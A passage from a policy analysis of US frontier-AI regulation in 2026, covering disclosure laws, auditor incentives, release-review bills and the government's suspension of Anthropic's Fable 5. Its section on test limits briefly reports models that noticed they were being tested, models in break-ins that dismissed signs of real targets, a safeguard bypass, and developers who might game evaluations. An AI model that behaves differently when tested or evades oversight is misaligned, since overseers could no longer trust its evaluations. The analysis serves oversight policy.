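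For smaller attacks, though, victims would lose the chance of compensation from a developer that could afford to pay. Certifiers might also compete by being lenient, since developers would choose among them. Ball relies on government to catch this, but officials would then need much the same expertise that the plan was meant to make unnecessary. And the extra protection may be too small a reward to attract any developers, because courts are often reluctant to hold a manufacturer responsible for a customer's deliberate crime.

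California has adopted a weaker version in SB 813. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that a voluntary audit by a licensed body is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability if someone later sues. This keeps victims' right to sue but gives companies less reason to take part. The state must publish its criteria for choosing these bodies by 1 May 2027.

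### Whether companies write their own rules

A coalition letter of September 2026 objected that disclosure lets companies write their own rules. This is largely true of SB 53, which lets each company decide which dangers would stop a release and how to test for them, then holds it to that decision. Companies therefore have good reason to keep their plans vague, because a plan that commits them to little is hard to violate.

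Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom admitted that the law "does a little, not enough".

Defenders reply that published plans can still improve behaviour. Outside experts can compare them and embarrass a company whose plan is weaker than its rivals', and investors and large customers can ask the company why it is weaker. A written plan also lets outsiders see when a company later weakens it, as when Anthropic changed its threshold for help with new kinds of weapon. The FRONTIER Act would strengthen this effect by requiring a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change to its plan, and by letting officials set minimum requirements for plans.

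Those requirements would mostly cover which topics a plan must address, such as risk thresholds and security, and a company could still choose a high threshold. Disclosure therefore works best where companies broadly agree on good practice and the main danger is that one of them quietly drops it. It would do much less to stop a determined company from taking a risk it had openly described.

### When the auditor's client pays

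Outside audits are meant to verify what AI developers disclose, but the developer usually hires the auditor, who may lose the contract for reporting bad news. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants there. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were far less likely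 to report a polluting plant as compliant, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

The FRONTIER Act contains some of these protections. The annual auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result. Verification organizations must disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary can order a new assessment to check an earlier one, much like the rechecks in Gujarat. The Under Secretary must also withdraw an organization's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards that it did not flag.

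However, developers would still choose whom to hire. The bill also shields a licensed organization from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some shield, few firms would take the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them. But a careless organization would then risk little except its licence, and officials may hesitate to withdraw that if only two or three organizations exist. Assigning organizations to developers at random and paying them from a central fund would be a cheap improvement, since the bill already charges large developers a registration fee.

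AI audits are also harder than pollution readings because there is no agreed way to measure whether a safeguard would stop a patient attacker. Many of the people qualified to judge have worked for the developers or hope to. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. California will require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards, but only from 2029. The White House deadline for developers to hire auditors is the end of 2026, well before any of these licensing systems could be ready.

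### Whether publication helps attackers

An attacker could learn from a detailed safety plan which requests a developer screens for or where its security is weak. The FRONTIER Act lets companies remove such details from what they publish, along with trade secrets and anything that could harm national security. They must describe and justify each removal, keep the full version for five years and send it to the Under Secretary. A company that releases a model confidentially for security reasons, perhaps to a group of defenders, may delay the public report if officials receive it first.

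These provisions address most of the danger, but companies may also use them to hide embarrassing results. If a removal from a verification organization's assessment seems too broad, the attorney general or a participating state can ask the Under Secretary to review it. The bill provides no similar review for removals from safety plans and model reports, which far more people are likely to read.

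Sending everything to officials also puts the secrets of every leading developer in one office, making it a prime target for foreign spies. The bill limits access to staff who need the information but sets no specific security standard. Officials could reduce the risk by inspecting the most sensitive material at the company and keeping no copy.

### Overriding state law

Developers complain that each state could pass its own law, with different definitions and deadlines. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act agree and want a uniform national standard to prevent a "patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The Trump administration has pursued the same aim since 2025. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with burdensome ones. Congress considered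 a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it.

The burden is fairly small so far. Only three states have enacted frontier laws, and all three require roughly the same kind of safety plan. A company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will usually also meet California's 15-day one. CSIS argues that states have been useful test beds, where the strictest proposals failed and more modest ones became law. The complaint will be stronger if California adopts its November recommendations, because a state that sets its own safety standards could require changes to a model that a company sells everywhere.

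The two House texts would override state law in different ways. The June draft would have suspended for three years every state law that specifically targeted AI model development, but left states free to regulate how people use AI (IAPP's *A view from DC*). The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

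The July bill would permanently override state rules, but only those on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. California's proposed emergency shutdown power is not among the overridden subjects and might survive, though a court would probably have to decide.

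Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises both the override and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident. But it drops the June draft's protections against retaliation, under which a dismissed employee could have won reinstatement and double back pay. Congress should restore those protections, because someone who knows that a company is hiding the theft of model weights has much to lose by reporting it.

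The override also bars states from imposing these rules on any AI developer, while the federal duties apply only to models that exceed 10^26 operations and have general-purpose output. States could not require a safety report for a specialised biology model or a dangerous smaller model, and the federal rules would not require one either.

The override of state rules would also take effect before the federal duties that replace them. Large developers would have a year to publish their first federal safety plan, and until then they would have no state or federal duty to publish one. The very large ones would have a year from the first licence to hire a verification organization, and officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If officials took all of that time, the first assessment might arrive two years after the law passed. Congress could avoid these gaps by letting each state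 rule lapse only when the federal duty that replaces it takes effect.

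## Testing models and approving or blocking their release

A developer can comply with a disclosure law by describing a serious risk, and then release the model anyway. Several proposals would therefore let a public authority block the release. Senate bill S. 5616 sets out an unusually detailed procedure for this. Senator Mitt Romney introduced it on 19 December 2024, fifteen days before the 118th Congress ended and he retired, and it never came close to passing.

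### The review procedure in S. 5616

The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would have had a year to design a test and a rubric, a standard scoring guide for judging the results. The U.S. Senate text then takes a developer through these steps:

1. The developer runs the government's test on its own model. The test measures whether the model can produce answers that raise CBRN or cyber risks above the baseline.
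2. The developer sends the office its results, with written notice that it wants to release the model.
3. The office may open a review and ask for any further material it needs. It has 90 days from the day it accepts the notice.
4. Officials use the rubric to judge whether the model has sufficient safeguards. They also check that the developer has obeyed the bill's other rules, such as those on protecting model weights.
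5. Within five days of finishing, the office tells the developer the outcome. It may prohibit the release if the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, and it must then explain why.
6. A developer that receives a refusal may ask for another review, which the office must give priority and finish within 90 days. It may also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

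S. 5616 would have given the office a veto over releases rather than a licensing power. Developers would not have needed approval before releasing a model, because the bill banned only the release of models that the office had already prohibited. A developer could have submitted its results one day and released the model the next. The bill allowed the Secretary to close this gap through regulations on the timing of notices, but did not require this. A later prohibition could probably have ended access to a model on the developer's own servers, but would have come too late for an open-weight model.

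The weakest part of the procedure is that developers test their own models. A company that wants to sell a model has little reason to search hard for its worst abilities, and the bill did not require officials to repeat any of the testing. The office also could not have started a review on its own initiative, even if attackers had found a way around a model's safeguards a year after its release.

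Letting the office skip a review was more sensible, because its budget was $50 million and most new models probably would not have needed 90 days of attention. But the bill did not specify how officials should choose which models to examine, so a politically connected company might have hoped to avoid a review.

### A licence with tiers

The senators' framework of April 2024 was stricter. According to the text AGORA reproduces, a developer would have had to notify officials before it began training a model and get a licence before releasing it. The licence would also have set how widely the developer could share the model. Officials could have licensed a low-risk model for open release, but a riskier one only for "vetted customers or limited public use".

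Tiers would be useful for a model like Mythos because officials could let defenders use it immediately and the public later. S. 5616 dropped the tiers, so the office's only formal choice was whether to prohibit the release. It could still have threatened to prohibit a release in order to negotiate a narrower one, though outsiders might never have learned the terms. The bill also counted any access outside the developer's custody as a release, so Anthropic would have needed the same test and notice to share Mythos with eleven partners as to offer it to everyone.

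The framework did not say how a model would move from one tier to the next. This matters because a restriction does less good once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Having licence restrictions expire after six months, unless officials renewed them and gave reasons, would stop a temporary precaution from becoming permanent. Publishing a model's weights should have to meet the highest standard because nobody can undo it.

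### What 190 days means at the current pace

Under S. 5616, one refusal and one successful re-review could have taken:

90 + 5 + 90 + 5 = 190 days

This leaves out the time the developer would need to improve the model, and any delay before the office accepted the notice. If the second review also ended in refusal, an appeal to the Secretary could have brought the total to 280 days.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) gives an idea of how much could change in that time. METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Since 190 days is about 6.2 months, the growth during one refusal and re-review would be:

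2^(6.2 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.3

The best public models in November could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend held, models released 190 days later would manage tasks of about 90 hours. A developer that the office had delayed for that long would be launching a product that its rivals had overtaken, unless the office had delayed them too.

The office's test would also become outdated. S. 5616 gave officials a year to design it and set no date for revising it. At the pace METR reports, the length of the tasks AI models can complete grows about tenfold in that time. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the trend may not hold for biology or chemistry, but a cyber test that was hard when officials began designing it could easily be too simple by the time they used it.

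A delay of 190 days is also close to the four to seven months by which the best Chinese open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. Refusing to approve a release would therefore give defenders more time, but it would not keep the ability from attackers for much longer than that.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's two proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a licensing system before Romney's group did. Their 2023 framework, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, would have made companies register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, controlling data and reporting incidents. The body could have audited applicants, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would have covered its staff.

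The licence depended much more on how a company worked than on what a particular model could do. Regulators supervise banks in a similar way. This approach lets a well-run company improve a model without waiting for an official decision each time, but a company can have all the right programmes and still build something dangerous. The framework was also far too broad for a law about mass-casualty attacks. It applied to general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which many companies can now match, and to models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

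Two years later the senators proposed a quite different approach in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. Nobody could release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part. Officials would run classified tests using teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, arrange blind evaluations where feasible, and then give the developer a formal report.

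The programme would set no pass mark, so a developer whose model performed very badly could release it the same day it received the report. The programme's main purpose is to collect evidence for Congress, which would receive a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and an update every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the programme effectively a regulatory scheme, because developers must hand over information or pay penalties, and predicts that it would turn into active regulation. The bill's text supports this worry because it doesn't define what counts as taking part or set a deadline for finishing a test, so officials could delay a release by continuing to ask for material. The bill also provides no new money, which makes delay more likely.

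Its list of incidents is also very broad, covering not only help for terrorists and hostile states but also a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labour markets. The shorter list in S. 5616 was much better. But the testing in S. 5616 was worse, because government teams imitating real attackers should find more than a company filling in an official test. A law that combined the Energy Department's testers with the written standard and deadlines of S. 5616 would be better than either bill.

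The summer's breakouts revived interest in the Energy Department proposal. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on it, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." They did not get a vote before the House left for a six-week recess.

### MONITOR, SAFE AI and the limits on pace

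The two bills that appeared in early December 2026 go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release and leave the testing to independent verification organizations. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress describes one such case, in which the administration had OpenAI begin with a limited preview of GPT-5.6. Schiff had already argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies, and for a law requiring them at every company (Schiff, 2026).

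Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the text of the draft SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under the draft, the government's own staff would test models before a company used them internally and again before it sold them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy, a Republican, said in a statement from Jacobs's office that companies should show "they've done their homework" before their models are widely used.

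Testing before internal use is the draft's biggest improvement on S. 5616, because breakouts and theft can both happen before a release. A coalition letter on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation, ARI (2026), also asked senators for closer examination before internal and external use. It is hard to decide when internal use begins, because engineers run unfinished versions of a model throughout training. An official check on each version would be unworkable. Checks at a few fixed points, such as before the model can write code for the company's own systems or reach the internet, seem more practical.

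The draft would also let CAISI make a company "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast its models gain abilities, or on the inputs used to develop them. A limit on inputs might allow a new model at most three times the computing power of the last one. Officials could check that fairly easily, but it might miss a jump that came from a better training method. A limit on abilities would address the danger more directly, but a company might learn that it had broken the limit only after training had finished. For example, nobody could have measured Mythos Preview's leap in its ability to write exploits before the model existed.

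Most of the SAFE AI draft would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once. At METR's pace, the length of task a model could do would double five times in those 18 months, from 27 hours to about 860 hours, or more than 21 weeks of full-time work. The trend may well not last that long, but Hashim and colleagues are right to call the delay the draft's biggest problem. Officials need time to write standards and hire staff, but they could start collecting notices and existing test results sooner.

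Senate negotiators had been working in September on another draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and create a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The strictest proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

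### What OpenAI and Anthropic would accept

OpenAI and Anthropic both support mandatory testing, but on terms that would make it hard for officials to stop a release.

OpenAI's position has shifted. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The company's 2026 blueprint takes a middle position. CAISI would have to test each frontier model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the strength of the requirement would then depend on CAISI's staffing. An agency with about $15 million a year might often miss the deadline, and developers could then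 release their models without the test.

In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, as Biometric Update reported. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The company confirmed that the draft was its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, outside evaluators would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

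The government could then block the model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the department would have to persuade a federal court. The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

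Safety advocates reacted angrily. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators, who could certify themselves, would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department write standards in their place. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim is very critical of the draft but thinks its rules on company security, escaped models and automated research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

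Having a judge decide is a reasonable protection, and Anthropic has good reason to want it after the government's directive against Fable 5 in June. The word "imminent" is a more serious flaw, because someone who gets useful help with a pathogen on the day of a model's release may need a year to act on it. A court could fairly conclude that no attack was imminent and leave the model on sale. The draft also leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it covers biological weapons and cyberattacks.

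The proposals differ most in who makes the final decision:

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release | On what standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal framework (2023) | The developer, subject to audit | An independent body, through its licence | Sound programmes for testing and managing risk |
| S. 5616 (2024) | The developer, with a government test | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Sufficient safeguards against CBRN and cyber risks |
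| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | The Department of Energy | Nobody, once the developer takes part | None |
| OpenAI's blueprint (2026) | CAISI | Nobody | None |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Independent verification organizations | A new Commerce Department regulator | Approval under the regulator's evaluation system |
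| SAFE AI draft (2026) | Government staff | The Secretary of Commerce | Government safety standards |

### What a test can miss

All these proposals depend on tests that can find a dangerous ability before attackers do. But a test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. After release, millions of users will try other approaches, some with better tools or more computing power than the testers had, so a test with a small budget can easily understate the danger.

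Safeguards are hard to test for a different reason. Suppose that testers try 300 times to get a model to help with a weapon and fail every time. The true success rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a run of 300 failures would happen about one time in twenty:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

An attacker who made 100 attempts at a 1% success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

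1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

This assumes that each attempt is independent. A real attacker learns from failures, so later attempts are more likely to succeed, but the developer may close the account long before the hundredth attempt.

Companies can also game a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An AI developer could train a model to refuse the questions in an official test but still answer similar ones. S. 5616 would have made this easier than necessary by giving every developer the test to run itself.

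A model may also behave differently in a test without anyone at the company intending it. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. By contrast, models in the 2026 break-ins dismissed signs that the systems they were attacking were real. In both cases, the model's behaviour in tests may not reliably predict its behaviour in use.

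Supporters reply that officials can make tests much better than this by keeping the questions secret, removing the safeguards to see what the model can do, and repeating the test after release. The Risk Evaluation Act already includes classified tests and blind evaluations. At present the main alternative is for developers to judge themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the companies or by firms they choose.

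Good tests are more useful for finding danger than for proving safety. GPT-6.2 Astra's takeovers of the Zero Energy network gave officials a concrete reason to act, but they would have learned much less if every attempt had failed. A law should therefore let officials restrict a model when a test reveals danger, and let them reconsider a model that has passed. S. 5616 allowed such restrictions but treated a pass as final, because its office could not reopen a case.

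### Delay and the cost to newcomers

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules, according to Solender. President Trump went further and called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. Neither statement included an estimate of the cost of delay, but one can be made from the earlier break-even example, which assumed that the models delayed in a year would have brought their users an extra $40 billion annually. If officials refused every model once, and each waited 190 days, users would lose about $21 billion. To break even, the law would have to cut the annual probability of an attack that killed 100,000 people by about 1.5 percentage points, or 1 in 68.

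But under S. 5616, only models that officials refused would have to wait. If those models accounted for a tenth of the benefits, the loss would be about $2 billion. Adding $200 million to run the system brings the required cut to about 0.16 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 620. A licence that made every model wait 90 days would require a cut of 0.72 points, as in the earlier example. On these assumptions, a veto costs much less than a licence because most models are never delayed.

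The drawback of requiring only notice is that a dangerous model may be available while officials are still examining it. A compromise would be to require a wait only for open-weight releases and for models that score highly on a short test of dangerous abilities. Developers could release other models after notifying officials.

Licensing also tends to hurt newcomers more than established companies. A start-up that spends $100 million a month would use up about $620 million during a 190-day delay, possibly with nothing to sell. An established rival could rely on income from models that officials had already approved. It would probably also get through the process faster, because it would know the officials and how they interpret the rubric.

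The compute threshold was the only real protection for newcomers in S. 5616. A start-up able to train a frontier model would have faced the same procedure as Google. Congress could help newcomers more by paying for the official test and requiring a faster decision on a company's first model. It should not lower the safety standard for small companies, because a dangerous model is just as useful to an attacker when its developer is small.

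### Approval before publication

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, stopping speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Opponents of licensing argue that publishing model weights is speech, so the First Amendment should protect it in the same way.

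Their best precedent is *Bernstein v. United States*, a dispute over encryption software. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code, because programmers use code to express ideas to one another. The court then withdrew that opinion and agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the court ruled again. Other courts may therefore find the opinion persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

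Model weights also differ from source code in that nobody can read a trillion weights and learn from them, as a programmer can with code. Courts have allowed some limits on code because of what it does. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it. A judge could well treat weights the same way. The free-speech claim is weaker still for a model on a company's own servers, because the company is selling a service and may never publish the model. The question remains unsettled, though in May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat even the chatbot's answers as protected speech.

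If weights do count as speech, the procedure for blocking a release will matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, go to court itself to keep a film off the screen, and carry the burden of proof. S. 5616 would have fallen well short of that standard. Its office had 90 days, appeals went to a Cabinet secretary, and a developer that wanted a judge would have had to sue. Anthropic's draft would come much closer, since the Commerce Department would have to go to court first. A law could combine the two approaches by letting officials hold a model for perhaps two weeks while a judge heard the evidence in private.

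There is also a precedent for stopping the publication of weapons information. In 1979 a US federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar material. Officials who refused a licence for an open-weight model could face the same problem if a Chinese company released an equally capable one while the courts were considering the refusal.

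### Handing models to the government

Officials need close access to a model to test it properly, but that access creates a security risk. The Risk Evaluation Act would let the Secretary of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights. If five developers complied, the Department of Energy would hold copies of the country's five most valuable models, which would attract foreign spies even more than a store of safety reports would.

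The Energy Department has protected nuclear weapons designs for decades, which makes it a better custodian than most agencies. Even so, Russian hackers got into its business networks in 2020 through compromised software from SolarWinds. A government copy needs at least as much protection as the developer's own, but the bill sets no security standard for the department's copies. S. 5616 was only slightly better, since it told the office to write procedures for protecting sensitive information but did not say how strong they had to be.

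As with sensitive reports, the simplest solution is for officials to work at the company and keep no copy of the model. They can examine the weights there, or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The SAFE AI draft would embed government testers in the companies, which should make copies less necessary. Only the most sensitive nuclear tests would be difficult to run this way, because the questions are secret. For those, a developer could temporarily install the model in a secure government facility and have it deleted afterwards.

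Some critics also fear that the government will take control of the models it tests. This fear has some basis in the Risk Evaluation Act, which lists "potential nationalization" among the options that the Energy Department must develop for preventing or managing superintelligence. The department could only propose nationalization, and Congress would have to pass another law to carry it out. But a department that already held the weights could easily use them for its own purposes, including spying or cyberattacks. Neither S. 5616 nor the Risk Evaluation Act bans using test copies for anything except testing, though such a ban would have no drawbacks.

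## Using existing legal powers before a law is passed

In June 2026 the US government used an export statute to effectively take two frontier models off the market, and it persuaded another company to delay a third by requesting it. Congress had passed no law on releasing AI models.

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, asked whether the government could use existing laws to track and license AI chips, the training of frontier models and their release. Their short answer was "no", but they found several laws that could provide some of this authority.

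### What the older laws can reach

The Defense Production Act is most useful for collecting information. Biden's 2023 order relied on it to make developers report their training plans and test results. Bullock and colleagues thought the legal objections to this were weak, but noted that officials had previously used the power for one-off surveys of an industry rather than permanent reporting. The act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects them from antitrust suits, so rival developers could agree on common safety standards.

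In theory the act goes much further. It lets the president allocate scarce materials and services for national defence, which could perhaps include reserving AI chips for developers that met safety requirements. But no president has used this power since the Cold War. Even in the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the act to speed up the production of masks and ventilators, not to stop companies making things. Any system built on the act would also depend on Congress renewing it, because the version that Bullock and colleagues described ran only until September 2025.

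Export controls allow the Commerce Department to stop a company from sending certain technology abroad, or showing it to a foreign national inside the United States, without a licence. The department can impose the licence requirement through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. Nvidia received one in August 2022 covering sales of some chips to China and Russia. However, the rules generally exempt software that a company has published for anyone to use, so they do not cover most open-weight models.

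Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and then regulate dealings with foreigners. Bullock and colleagues suggested that the president might use the act to make American developers pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions overseas. But the act exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights count.

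Export controls and the emergency act both require a foreign connection, so they would do little about Americans planning attacks at home, such as the two men who consulted chatbots before the 2025 bombings.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced how good its Mythos model was at finding software flaws. According to Tom's Hardware, an abandoned draft from May would have asked developers for access to their models 90 days before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some of those involved wanted to make early access mandatory, but David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, got the period cut to 30 days and kept the arrangement voluntary.

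*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models did well enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and work with officials to select those partners. The public might wait considerably longer than 30 days, since that period ends before the partners get access.

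The test covers only cyber abilities. A model that was unusually helpful for making a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. Biden's order covered both dangers and made reporting compulsory, but it did not call for developers to hand over a model before release.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that officials can widen or narrow a classified definition without telling the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes having government-funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the models first, and publishing criteria for trusted partners. Both changes are sensible, and neither would reveal the secret tests.

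The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing" or preclearance requirement. This means only that the section creates no licensing power, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls, which it did ten days later.

### Eighteen days without Fable

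On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company, quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company would need a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models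 for everyone.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round one of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified some software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one.

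Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, the suspension denied Chinese military intelligence almost nothing. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but more than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

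On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw Lutnick's letter, write that as conditions of the settlement Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also said it would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for government tests.

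Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the system also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to see why the old ones justified a worldwide suspension.

In a short public explanation, Lutnick wrote that two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). No other developer could have worked out from this how to avoid the same treatment.

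### OpenAI's delayed launch

The two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 shortly before its planned launch. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

On 26 June OpenAI released the model in preview to around 20 organisations that the government had approved (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The public got access on 9 July.

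OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls the limited launch a short-term step that should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. Sam Altman was more diplomatic in July, describing a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Fortune, 2026).

News reports said the administration had given OpenAI permission for a release. A White House official denied this and told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). That may be literally true, since no letter or licence requirement seems to have bound OpenAI. But the company agreed to the request while its main rival's best models were still offline under a government order.

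### The framework nobody can read

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary system. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, and the next day it briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The administration decided not to publish the framework, even though it is not classified, unlike the test and threshold for covered models, as The Next Web notes.

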